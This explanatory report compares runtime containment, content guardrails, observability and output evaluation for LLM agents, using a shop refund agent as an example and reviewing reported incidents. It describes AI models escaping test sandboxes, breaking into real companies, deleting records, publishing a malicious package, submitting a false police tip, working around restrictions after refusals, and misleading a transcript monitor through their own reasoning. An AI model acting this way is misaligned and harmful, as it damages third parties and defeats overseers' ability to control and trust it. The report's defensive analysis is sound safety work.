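# Containment, observability, content guardrails and output evaluation in LLM safety tooling: one tool or several

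## The four jobs and what each one does to a single agent action

LLM safety tooling is the software that a team puts around a large language model (LLM) to do four jobs. Runtime containment limits what the model can do, content guardrails filter what it reads and writes, observability records what happened, and output evaluation measures how good the results are. Some products do all four jobs, while others do just one.

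Much of this tooling exists because of agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions and seeing their results until a task ends. A program called the harness runs the loop and gives the model a list of tools, such as a search of an order database or a function that sends email. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes either another tool call or a final answer.

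The model never touches a database or a bank account itself. Other software carries out its requests and can refuse them. Any place in the system where a request can be refused is an enforcement point, and it checks only what passes through it. Ready-made frameworks for building agents run the loop, but the software company Red Hat warns that they do not come with observability, evaluation or cost control, so a team has to add those.

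### What each job is

Runtime containment means limits that software enforces while the agent runs, regardless of what the model outputs. It comes in three forms. A resource limit is a ceiling on money, tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure and bill text), steps, retries or time, which the software checks before the next call. A permission check allows, refuses or escalates a particular tool call before it runs. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) says a sandbox should restrict the files the agent can see, the networks it can reach, and its credentials, which it should get only by explicit grant. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts runtime controls in much the same way and gives a reason to use more than one: a quota reduces the damage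 a compromised agent can do but cannot prevent a single high-impact action.

A content guardrail is a filter that reads prompts or replies and blocks, edits or flags them based on their content. Often it is a classifier, a smaller model trained to sort text into types of hazard. According to *AgentTrust* (2026), Llama Guard, a well-known family of such classifiers, classifies the command `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything on a Unix machine, based on the surrounding text, without considering that the deletion can't be undone. The paper promotes its own checker, but Microsoft, which sells classifiers, describes nearly the same limitation. It says classifiers often receive only isolated text, with no information about which tool is about to run.

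Observability means recording a system's behaviour in enough detail to explain afterwards what it did. Its main product is the trace, a record of one run with a timed entry (span) for each model call and tool call. Output evaluation means scoring outputs for quality or safety, on a test set before release or on a sample of live traffic. The scorer may be ordinary code, a person, or an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria).

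| Job | Question it answers | What it reads | When it acts | Can it stop an action? | What it leaves behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runtime containment | May this action go ahead, and with what access? | Tool name and arguments, the caller's identity, running totals of cost and steps | Before each call, and during it in the case of a sandbox | Yes | A decision to allow, refuse or escalate |
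| Content guardrail | Is this text acceptable? | Prompts and replies, sometimes the text inside tool calls | Before the model reads the text, or before the text goes any further | Only by blocking the text that would lead to it | A flag, a block or an edited text |
| Observability | What happened? | Every model call and tool call, with times and costs | Throughout the run | No | A trace |
| Output evaluation | Was the result good? | Finished outputs, traces, the final state of the systems involved | Before release, or after a live run | No, though a bad score can hold back a release | Scores and alerts |

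The explicit four-way separation comes from the early 2026 documentation of veronica-core, an open-source library for runtime containment, whose developer distinguished it from observability, content guardrails and evaluation. The project page for a later version, *VERONICA-core*, still contrasts it with prompt filters and recording tools but no longer mentions evaluation.

### One refund, step by step

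Suppose an online kitchen equipment shop has a support agent with tools to look up orders, read the returns policy, issue refunds and send emails. The shop lets the agent issue refunds under $200 on its own and wants staff to decide anything larger. A customer writes that a $180 coffee grinder was a mistake and asks for a refund. To be helpful, the customer also pastes in a full card number.

The message first reaches a content guardrail, which finds no abuse or hidden instructions aimed at the model. It does find the card number, so it masks the number and passes on the rest of the message.

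The model looks up the order, reads the returns policy and then proposes a refund in a tool call that names `process_refund` and gives an amount of 180. The proposal is only text at this point, so no money has moved. A proposal to refund $18,000 would look the same except for the digits.

The permission check comes next. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls*, which announces new features in Amazon's platform for running agents, includes a sample rule almost identical to the shop's. It permits a call to the refund tool only if an authenticated user has the role "refund-agent" and the amount is below $200, so a refund of $180 by such a user passes. A gateway, which is a proxy between the agent and its tools, intercepts the call and evaluates the rule before the tool runs. The result depends only on the role, the tool and the amount, and not on the customer's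 tone, the model's reasoning or the choice of model.

Jinno (2025), in *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent*, tested this with a $1,000 limit by sending two refund requests directly to the gateway. The gateway allowed the $500 refund and denied the $2,000 one, with an error message that gave the reason as "no determining policies". The system refuses any action that no rule permits, so it denied the large refund even though no rule forbade it. The test was run without a model because the check does not need one.

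If the grinder had cost $250, the refusal would have gone back to the model as the result of its tool call, and the model could have told the customer that a colleague would look into it. The shop could also have the check send the refund to a person for approval. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes this process in the company's agent toolkit. The run records that it needs approval instead of executing the tool, the application can store the run's state for as long as the review takes, and the run resumes from that state once someone approves or rejects the call. Microsoft has published an open specification for such rules, which lists eight points in a run where a check can sit, from startup to shutdown. The refund cap belongs at the point just before the tool call.

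The harness also checks the run against its resource limits, say one dollar of model usage and twenty steps. The one-dollar limit is easy to confuse with the refund cap, but it applies to the cost of running the agent, not the amount the agent can refund.

Then the refund runs, with restricted credentials. The payment company accepts requests only from someone who holds a key, and the agent should not be able to read that key. *Airlock* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's OpenShell, a system for isolating agents, keeps the two apart. The agent runs in a sandbox whose only network path leads to a supervisor outside. The supervisor checks the outgoing request against policy, adds the credentials, opens the real connection and relays the data. For the shop, it would add a key that can only refund existing orders. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, follows the same principle in a passage that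 the programmer Willison (2026) quotes: credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot be stolen from it, whether by a user, an outside attacker or a model that finds an unexpected route.

The model writes to the customer that the money is on its way, and a content guardrail reads this reply too before it leaves.

The tracing software has been recording throughout. Microsoft says its own product captures the inputs, reasoning steps, tool calls, outputs, delays and cost of a run. The shop's trace would hold the masked message, each call to the model, the order lookup, the decision of the permission check, the refund and the payment company's response. The recording doesn't affect the refund, and perhaps nobody will ever open the trace.

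That night an evaluation samples the run, and an LLM judge checks the trace against the returns policy. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, and the customer bought the grinder 41 days ago, so the refund was wrong. The content guardrail found no prohibited content, the amount was under the cap and the credentials were correct, but the shop is still $180 short. A low score does not bring the money back, but it can set off an alert, and the shop can turn the case into a test that the next version of the agent has to pass before release.

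Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an evaluation of a very similar task, a refund for a frustrated customer. A language model scores whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the policy it had looked up. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and finished within ten turns. Another check tests whether the shop's systems end up listing the ticket as "resolved" and the refund as "processed". This check is included because what an agent says can differ from what happened. For example, an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

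Anthropic's evaluation and the AWS permission check apply nearly the same condition to the refund amount, but the permission check stops an excessive refund, while the evaluation reports one that has already happened. An excessive refund costs nothing in a test environment, but with live customers it costs whatever the agent paid out.

### "Guardrail" and "containment"

Two words in this field have more than one meaning, and product descriptions rarely make clear which one applies.

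Some writers use "guardrail" to mean a text filter, while others use it for any limit on an agent. OpenAI uses it for automatic checks on inputs, outputs and tool behaviour. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, includes an agent's scoped credentials, per-tool permissions, spending caps and sandbox among its guardrails, along with content filtering. *Faramesh* (2026), which proposes a system for authorising agent actions, describes guardrails as only turning a prompt into a filtered output, with no further control over a proposed action once it has passed the filter.

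Some guardrails can stop a tool call, although someone who had read only *Faramesh* would conclude that none can. In Microsoft's Foundry platform, a guardrail is a set of controls in which classifiers can scan the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. For agents, a detected risk leads to a block. The scans of tool calls and responses are still in preview. The classifiers look for such things as hate, violence, attacks hidden in prompts and personal data. With the possible exception of a preview control for "task adherence", none of them is designed to flag a polite, well-formed request to refund $2,000.

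From here on, "content guardrail" means a filter that judges text by what it says. A rule that decides on a tool call based on the tool's name, its arguments and the caller's identity is a permission check, even if the vendor calls it a guardrail. A classifier that reads the text inside a tool call counts as a content guardrail, even though it runs at an enforcement point, because it judges the text by what it says.

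"Containment" also has more than one meaning. The developer of veronica-core uses it for limits on budget, steps and retries, and lists tool-server isolation as not yet built. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how harnesses work, presents the sandbox as the engineering solution for containing an agent's side effects. *Quine* (2026), which describes a way to run each agent as an ordinary operating-system process, puts both under one heading, with the kernel capping the agent's resource use and restricting its privileges.

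This report uses "runtime containment" in the broad sense, which is more useful, to cover resource limits, permission checks and sandboxes. It uses the narrower terms where the difference matters, which is often. For example, a one-dollar budget won't stop an agent without a sandbox from deleting a disk, since that can cost a fraction of a cent, and even an excellent sandbox won't cap an agent's spending if no budget is set.

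### A rival division

Tiwari (2026), in *Agent guardrails, action gates, harnesses, and governance*, divides the field into four layers that only partly match the four jobs. Guardrails are filters on text, as above. The action gate is what this report calls the permission check. The harness is broader than in this report because it includes the sandbox and the agent's memory as well as the program that runs the loop, and Tiwari regards it as infrastructure more than as a safety feature. Governance means deciding what agents may do in the first place. Tiwari treats observability as a shared store rather than a layer. The harness provides this store, and every layer writes its records to it.

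Tiwari mainly criticizes teams for installing content filters but skipping the action gate, and calls this the most common failure among teams that consider themselves safe, but gives no figures. In the refund example, a polite request for $2,000 would pass every text filter, and without the permission check the refund would go through.

The four jobs leave out one part of Tiwari's scheme, governance. Someone at the shop chose the $200 limit, and someone has to review it when prices rise or when customers learn what the agent will approve without a human. The gateway enforces whatever limit it is given, whether $200 or $20,000. Tiwari's scheme has no layer for scoring finished work, so the refund on day 41 would have gone unnoticed unless an auditor happened to read that trace.

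## Working out which job can stop which failure

The refund on day 41 went through because none of the shop's checks looked at the date of purchase. A better text filter would not have stopped the next late refund, and the shop would have lost another $180. Answering three questions before choosing a tool usually shows which job could have stopped the failure. Is the harm in the text itself or in an action the system takes? Does the team have to prevent the harm, or can it repair the damage afterward? Can a rule detect the fault in a single case, or does the fault show only across many cases?

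### The three questions

The choice between a content guardrail and containment depends on whether the model's text would do harm if no software acted on it. A stranger's card number in a reply does harm as soon as the customer reads it, so stopping it requires a tool that checks replies, which is a content guardrail. A tool call that deletes a table does no harm until software executes it, so stopping it is a job for containment.

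Some failures depend on both what the model writes and what its tools do. An email to the wrong customer does harm through its text, but only because a tool sends it. Either a permission check or a content filter could stop it, but the permission check is probably easier to build. It can compare the recipient's address with the one on the order, while a filter would have to infer the intended recipient from the text.

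Whether a team can repair the damage depends more on the system around the agent than on the agent. If an agent deletes a database, a team with hourly backups loses up to an hour of data and the time it takes to restore the rest, while a team with no backup may lose the business. The team also has to find the damage in time. The shop can perhaps reverse a refund the next morning, but probably not three months later, so a nightly check is good enough and a quarterly one is not. It also matters who suffers the damage. The shop can choose to accept a $180 loss of its own, but it can't accept damage on behalf of a stranger whose server its agent has broken into.

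The last question is whether a rule can decide a single case. A rule can check whether an amount is under $200, but it takes a person or an LLM judge to tell whether a reply was helpful. Some faults show only over many runs, so they call for evaluation. If an agent's share of wrong answers rises from 2% to 5%, each new wrong answer looks just like the earlier ones, and only a count reveals the change. Faults that show only over many steps within one run, such as a runaway loop, call for a resource limit, because the harness can keep a running total and check it before the next call.

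A team can change which job can stop a failure by giving the check more information. If the shop's gateway looked up the purchase date in the order database, "no refunds after 30 days" would be as easy to enforce as the cap. The date has to come from the database, because if the model supplies it in the tool call, the check is only as reliable as the model. The team would still need evaluation for refunds that no rule settles, such as one that depends on whether a scratched lid counts as a defect.

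### Five common failures

| Failure | Words or act? | Stop it beforehand, or repair it? | Rule for one case, or many cases? | Job that can stop it | What helps afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runaway loop | Act | Beforehand, because the provider bills for every call already made | A rule on the run's total steps or cost | Containment (resource limit) | The trace shows which call kept failing |
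| Personal data in a reply | Words | Beforehand, because nobody can make the reader forget it | A rule for fixed formats such as card numbers, judgement for the rest | Content guardrail on the reply | The trace shows which lookup the data came from |
| Deleted database | Act | Beforehand, unless there is a recent backup | A rule on the tool and its target | Containment (permission check, or credentials that cannot delete) | A backup, and a trace that shows what the agent ran |
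| Plausible but wrong refund | Act | Repairable if it is small and someone notices soon | A rule where the check has the facts, judgement elsewhere | Containment (permission check), for the part a rule covers | Evaluation finds the others |
| Slow fall in quality | Mostly words | Repairable | Many cases | None during a run, though evaluation can hold back a bad release | Evaluation of live samples, with traces to find the cause |

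veronica-core's developer gives the example of a runaway loop that costs $12,000 over a weekend. Spread evenly over 48 hours, that is $250 an hour, so a $50 limit would stop the loop after twelve minutes. If someone first read an alert on Monday morning, the money would already be spent.

A guardrail is the last chance to stop an agent from leaking personal data, but limiting what the agent can access often works better. An agent whose credentials open only the current customer's records can't leak anyone else's, whatever it writes. The guardrail then only has to deal with data the agent legitimately holds, such as a card number the customer pasted in.

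Real incidents can be harder to place. Agents acting on accounts, infrastructure and money are now common enough that the AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harm from AI, has a group for them in its list for May to July 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, which summarises an October 2026 report by Anthropic, includes a case from ordinary work. Claude Mythos 5, a model that an Anthropic researcher was using, queried a state agency's database without paying the agency's fee for the data. The model's action caused the harm, and paying the fee would presumably repair it. A rule to prevent it is hard to write because the agency's dashboard is open to any visitor, so a list of permitted sites could well include it. A check would have to tell the requests that the agency meant visitors to make from those it didn't, and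 that takes judgement about each request.

### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic's safety testing in 2026 led to a much more serious set of incidents. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model is given a fictional scenario and must break into a machine on a practice network to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Companies use them to measure how well a model can hack before they release it. An outside firm, Irregular, built and hosted these practice environments.

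An incident at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to look for problems of its own. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026). In a statement quoted by Good Morning America, OpenAI said the main lesson was that "model security and safety must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities".

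Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search that followed. The company began it on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It found three incidents across six of 141,006 runs. In each incident, a Claude model had reached the open internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines connected without either company knowing.

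In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later reported, in September, that the model also deleted records. The model recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

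In the second incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

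By the three questions, preventing these failures is clearly a job for containment, specifically for the sandbox's limits on network access. Breaking into a computer is an act. The victims were strangers, so Anthropic couldn't accept the damage on their behalf and had to prevent it. One short rule covers every case: a machine in the exercise may connect to nothing outside it. Containment was supposed to be in place but failed, and there were few other defenses. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the first report, Anthropic says it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

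Content guardrails were deliberately left out. The exercise was meant to measure hacking, which the classifiers that normally accompany a released Claude model would block.

Observability worked only in part, because the software recorded every run, so Anthropic could find the incidents, but nobody was reading the records as the runs happened. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time, but generally ran automated reviews only on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so a small random sample would most likely contain none of them.

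Evaluation failed less obviously. The exercises were evaluations, but of skill rather than conduct. Anthropic also tests its models' conduct before release, but says those tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

The only automated control that the first report credits with stopping anything was run by a third party, PyPI, whose security systems removed the package. By the time of that report, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

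The prompt's statement that the model had no internet access did none of the four jobs. It was false, and no software enforced it. It may have made things worse, because a model told that it has no internet access has a reason to assume a real server is fake. In later guidance, Anthropic asked its partners to phrase such limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment.

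### The incident that the search missed

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The July search, which used an AI agent to review the transcripts, had missed the runs involved, which also had internet access. The incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It brought the total to seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

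The network limit failed here too, and the harness also lacked something simpler, a working way for the agent to abort the task. When the model found that its target was no longer accessible, it tried to abort and could not, and it tried seven more times later in the run. It went on to break into third-party systems.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed in a second pass. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as severe. This is fairly good evidence that there was no fifth, though the first pass could find only incidents that left such signs in a transcript. A late search also depends on complete records, since a transcript deleted in the spring could not have turned up in August.

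The investigation changed Anthropic's view of the cause. In July the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that view and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It had rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and the model backed down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

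The research model had looked like the best-behaved of the three because it stopped on its own. When Anthropic reran it from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time.

For someone building a stack, the dispute about the cause matters less than it may seem. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and that holds whether the models were honestly mistaken or reasoning towards a convenient conclusion. The three questions help identify a job that can stop a failure, but they don't explain why the model acted as it did. Anthropic also argues that Claude itself should behave appropriately even when other layers fail, but a team that buys access to a model has far more influence over the network than over the model's training.

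### Whether another job would have caught it

Anthropic also ran its existing monitors over the transcripts of the first three incidents to see what each would have caught.

| Monitor | When it acts | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifiers against hacking, as used on released models | During the session, which a single flag ends | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
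| Auto mode, a classifier of proposed actions in the coding tool Claude Code | Before each tool call | 66% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied |
| Offline monitor of transcripts | After the run | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Flagged, probably only because the model had put the harm into words |

The classifiers against hacking would have ended every one of these sessions within the first 7,000 tokens, before the model had attacked anything, probably because the instructions describe an attack. They would have ended the legitimate exercises in the same way, which is why Anthropic doesn't use them there. An attack on a practice server can consist of the same commands as an attack on a real one. Whether the attack is a crime depends on who owns the target machine, and a filter that looks for hacking in the text can't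 determine that.

Auto mode judges each proposed action before it runs. If it blocks the action, the model receives a refusal and can try something else, so the percentages don't directly measure harm prevented. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target after a refusal, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was refused again. Claude Code prompts the user after three refusals in a row, and Anthropic relies on this to stop a persistent model, but an overnight test may have no user to answer. The research model's figure may be as low as 7% because its run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, and auto mode had instructions not to block those.

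The offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards, so it could not have stopped anything, but it could have alerted people sooner. With Mythos 5, it would probably have failed to do even that. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcripts and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. This is a good reason to test any monitor that is itself a language model both with and without the agent's reasoning.

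### The repairs

The first fix Anthropic set out on August 31 is isolation by default. Cybersecurity evaluations, including those that partners run, should take place in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox.

The partners also have to verify this configuration before every evaluation. Of the repairs, this one addresses the original fault most directly and is probably the easiest. A script that tries to open an outside web page from inside the sandbox, and blocks the run if the page loads, would have exposed a connection that had been open since at least January. Anthropic reviewed its own evaluations and found various misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, which suggests that such faults are not rare, though none of these led to a break-in elsewhere. This check can't catch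 a flaw that nobody knows about, so Anthropic also asks partners to have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access, before the real runs start.

The third repair is a real-time classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It is a content guardrail that sits where a permission check would. These exercises allow hacking but not leaving the environment, so this classifier, unlike those that look for hacking, can stay on during a test.

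Ending the task goes further than auto mode does, which is useful because Mythos 5 kept trying after a refusal. The person who gets the alert can find out what happened and repair what can be repaired, but is too slow to be the main defence. Willison (2026) concluded from the July report that keeping a close eye on these sandboxes is crucial. An attentive person would have had time to step in during runs of 10 hours or more, but the malicious package reached 15 systems in about an hour.

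Anthropic reports that the new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the incidents, but gives no percentages like those it gives for the older monitors. It built the new monitors after the incidents, with these failures in mind, so one would expect them to do well on at least the same transcripts.

Two further measures deal with situations that isolation doesn't cover. The first is for evaluations that need internet access. In August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. For such tests, Anthropic wants to work out with the evaluator whether monitoring can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look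 for other ways to complete it. Two of the three July incidents began when the model could not reach its fictional target.

### The false police tip

One of the milder cases in the October report is harder to sort. On the night of July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model submitted the form, claiming to have seen someone matching "the description" near the street named on the page, although the page described no suspect.

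The harm came from a false tip, but the tip mattered only because the model submitted it. A content guardrail would have had little reason to block the message, which was polite, contained no threat or personal data, and read much like a real tip. The only problem was that no witness existed, and a filter can't detect that from the text. A permission check could have applied a very simple rule that test agents may not submit forms on live websites.

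No such check stopped the submission. The model had only instructions, and ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that these barred logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Better instructions might not have been enough. Search Engine Journal describes another evaluation in which the same model was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted several times anyway because it expected one more confirmation page.

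Again, the control that worked belonged to the other side: the police site flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Officials did not explain why. Anthropic's records also worked, but slowly. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, the company discovered the submission on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and only then stopped the automated testing that had produced it. It told the police on October 7 and published its report on October 9. The police called the delay unacceptable. If the tip had reached a detective, discovering it after 72 days would have been far too late to prevent harm.

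Most of the other behaviour in the October report was what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task as given "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). In response, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Previously it had done so only for some high-risk and cybersecurity ones. The cutoff is to last until the company confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

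Search Engine Journal adds that Anthropic's new blocking measures stopped every reported case when the company tested them. As with the July incidents, Anthropic already knew about these cases, and the result doesn't show how many harmless actions the measures would also block. The cutoff doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't depend on a classifier, but it also rules out every task that needs the live web. Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customer products, so a team that builds agents on them still has to decide which sites its agents can reach and whether they may submit anything there.

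## Containment: setting limits on spending, actions and access

Deciding which sites an agent can reach is one part of containing it. Resource limits are the quickest controls to add, because they work the same way whatever tools the agent has. Permission checks take longer, since someone has to review the tools and write rules for them. Isolation often means changing where the agent runs. Adding controls in that order suits most teams, but an agent that writes and runs its own code needs isolation first.

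### Limits on steps, retries and time

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets, taken from the public issue trackers of 21 projects. A loop cost one Claude Code user $235 in four days, and a user of another tool reported about $2,150 in unintended charges. Because Khan searched specifically for such failures, the catalogue shows that they recur across projects but not how common they are.

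The simplest limit is a maximum number of steps. With the open-source containment library *VERONICA-core*, a developer can wrap an agent's function and set a limit of, say, 20 steps. After that, the library blocks the next model call. This guarantees that a loop ends, but the run can still be expensive because one step can cost far more than another. Khan tested the step counters of three agent frameworks against a spending cap of about half a cent, and in the worst case spending reached almost 14 times the cap.

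Repetition is another sign of a loop. veronica-core measures it by dividing the number of distinct words two texts share by the number that appear in either. Two outputs that share 40 of 50 distinct words score 0.8. An agent that rewords the same failed request each time would score lower, so a team still needs the step ceiling.

Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry failed calls. Suppose an application calls an agent framework, the framework calls a tool, and the tool calls the model. Each layer tries once and then retries up to three times. If the model keeps failing, the tool calls it four times before giving up, the framework runs the tool four times, and the application runs the framework four times. One click therefore causes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to the model, even though no layer's own count goes above four.

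If three layers of software each retry a failed call three times, one request can become 64 calls. This calculation predates LLM agents. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large web services, applies it to an overloaded database. In *The $0.64 bug*, veronica-core's developer, amabito, applies it to model calls. At one cent per call, a one-cent task then costs 64 cents. That assumes the provider charges for failed calls, which it may not do if it never returned any text. If the three retries include the first attempt, as they do in amabito's own benchmark, the total is 27 calls.

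A single cap of five retries for the whole run limits that click to six calls, however many layers there are. A step limit can't replace this cap, because ten steps with four attempts each make 40 calls but still count as ten steps.

Time limits have a similar problem when each layer sets its own. A lower layer can keep working for a caller that has already timed out, and with an agent that work may consist of paid model calls. Google recommends setting one deadline at the top layer and passing the remaining time down. If a server with 30 seconds uses 7 before it calls another server, the second one gets 23.

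A circuit breaker temporarily blocks calls to a model or agent that keeps failing. Like an electrical breaker, it is closed in normal operation and lets calls through. After a set number of failures it opens, and further calls fail at once without reaching the model or agent. After a cooling-off period it becomes half-open and lets a trial call through. The breaker closes if that call succeeds and reopens if it fails.

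In a guide to using *VERONICA-core* with AG2, a framework for teams of agents, the breaker opens after three failures. Each agent has its own breaker, so one broken agent doesn't stop the healthy ones. In an emergency, a shared safe mode blocks every agent immediately, and an operator has to take two separate steps to leave it. In the guide's example, only an empty reply counts as a failure, so the breaker would never open for an agent that promptly returns wrong answers.

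Stopping a run abruptly can waste everything it has spent so far, so veronica-core has four responses: allow, degrade, rate-limit and halt. A degraded call goes through in a reduced form, for example with its output capped at 2,048 tokens. TokenOps, a cost-control system published by Microsoft, similarly switches to a cheaper model at about 80% of the budget and prompts the agent to answer from what it already has. It halts the run only at the budget cap.

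In Microsoft's test of 27 trials, the average cost of a run fell from $0.068 to $0.014, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. The baseline had no limits, so the test doesn't show how much the gentler steps add to a plain cap. Finishing within the cap also doesn't mean the answer was good.

### Reserving the money before the call

A dollar ceiling is harder to enforce than a step ceiling, because nobody knows exactly what a call costs until it has finished. Some tools check the total after each call, which lets one call too many through. Checking beforehand solves this when the agent makes one call at a time, but an agent often makes several at once.

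Suppose a run has spent $0.90 of a $1.00 budget, and the agent starts three parallel calls that will cost $0.08 each. Each call passes its budget check because the check adds only that call's cost to the $0.90 already spent, which gives $0.98. Together the calls cost $0.24, so the run ends at $1.14.

The remedy is to set the money aside before the call, as veronica-core does in two phases called reserve and commit. The first call reserves $0.08, which raises the total to $0.98. The second and third checks each add another $0.08 to that total, get $1.06 and block their calls, so the run stops at $0.98. Reading the total and adding the reservation must be one indivisible step, or two checks can still read the same total.

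Khan tested this with agents that share a budget. The usual way to make a step indivisible is a lock. The agents overspent in all 30 runs when the budget counter had no lock, and in none of 30 when it was properly locked. Khan also wrote a Rust library that makes the compiler reject any program that tries to copy a budget or spend it twice. The library kept to the cap no better than the locked counter did, but with it a programmer can't forget the lock.

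A lock inside one process can't enforce a spending limit shared by several processes. While building TokenOps, Microsoft's engineers gave two agents in separate processes a shared cap of $2. Each process counted its own spending from zero, so together they could spend $4, and every test still passed. The engineers moved the count into one shared ledger. Reading that ledger before every call requires a network request, so by default TokenOps reads a local copy and updates the ledger just after the call. This is faster, but some of the original race can still occur. veronica-core can also share its counts between processes, though it doesn't yet coordinate budgets across separate tool servers.

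The spending check depends on the estimated cost of each call. If a call estimated at $0.08 costs $0.12, the run in the example ends at $1.02. If a call estimated at $0.12 would have cost $0.08, the check refuses it even though it would have fit within the limit, and the run stops at $0.90. After each call, the software replaces the reservation with the actual charge, so an error affects the calls in progress but doesn't build up over the run.

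The safe choice is to overestimate what each call will cost. Khan's library bases its estimate on the input length and the maximum output length, then adds a safety margin. By default, it reserves four to six times the actual cost. At four times, each $0.08 call needs $0.32 left in the budget before it can start, so a run with a $1.00 budget would stop at $0.72. Counting the input exactly with the provider's tokenizer brings the reservation close to the actual cost, but in Khan's tests it added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to every call.

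Even high estimates can be too low for models that reason before they answer. According to Khan, providers bill for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on output length doesn't cover, and first attempts to allow for it have been wrong by a factor of ten. Khan recommends using the provider's own limits on reasoning as the main cap for such models.

Sometimes the software never receives the cost of a call, for example because the connection dropped. When this happens, the system described in *Agent libOS* (2026), which runs agents with limited rights, charges the full amount reserved for the call. It releases the money only if it can establish that the call never started.

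### Permission checks and when to ask a person

A run can stay well within its budget and still refund the wrong customer. The kitchen shop's rule for refunds could look like this, where the first line that applies decides:

```
tool: process_refund
  refuse   if order.customer is not session.customer
  refuse   if amount > order.total
  allow    if amount < 200
  ask      otherwise
```

The rule should block any call that staff would never approve, such as a refund to a stranger. Sending it to a person would waste time and risk a mistaken approval. The rule should send a call to a person when the right answer depends on something it can't check, such as whether a $250 mixer arrived damaged. The order and the customer's identity, like the purchase date, have to come from the shop's own systems.

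Rules work less well on a tool that accepts free text, such as a command line. A sample rule for veronica-core denies any shell command that matches `rm`, so it blocks `rm -rf /tmp/data`. But an agent that can run Python can delete the same folder in one line without typing `rm`. It is usually better to give the agent a narrow tool with a few named arguments than a shell and a list of forbidden words.

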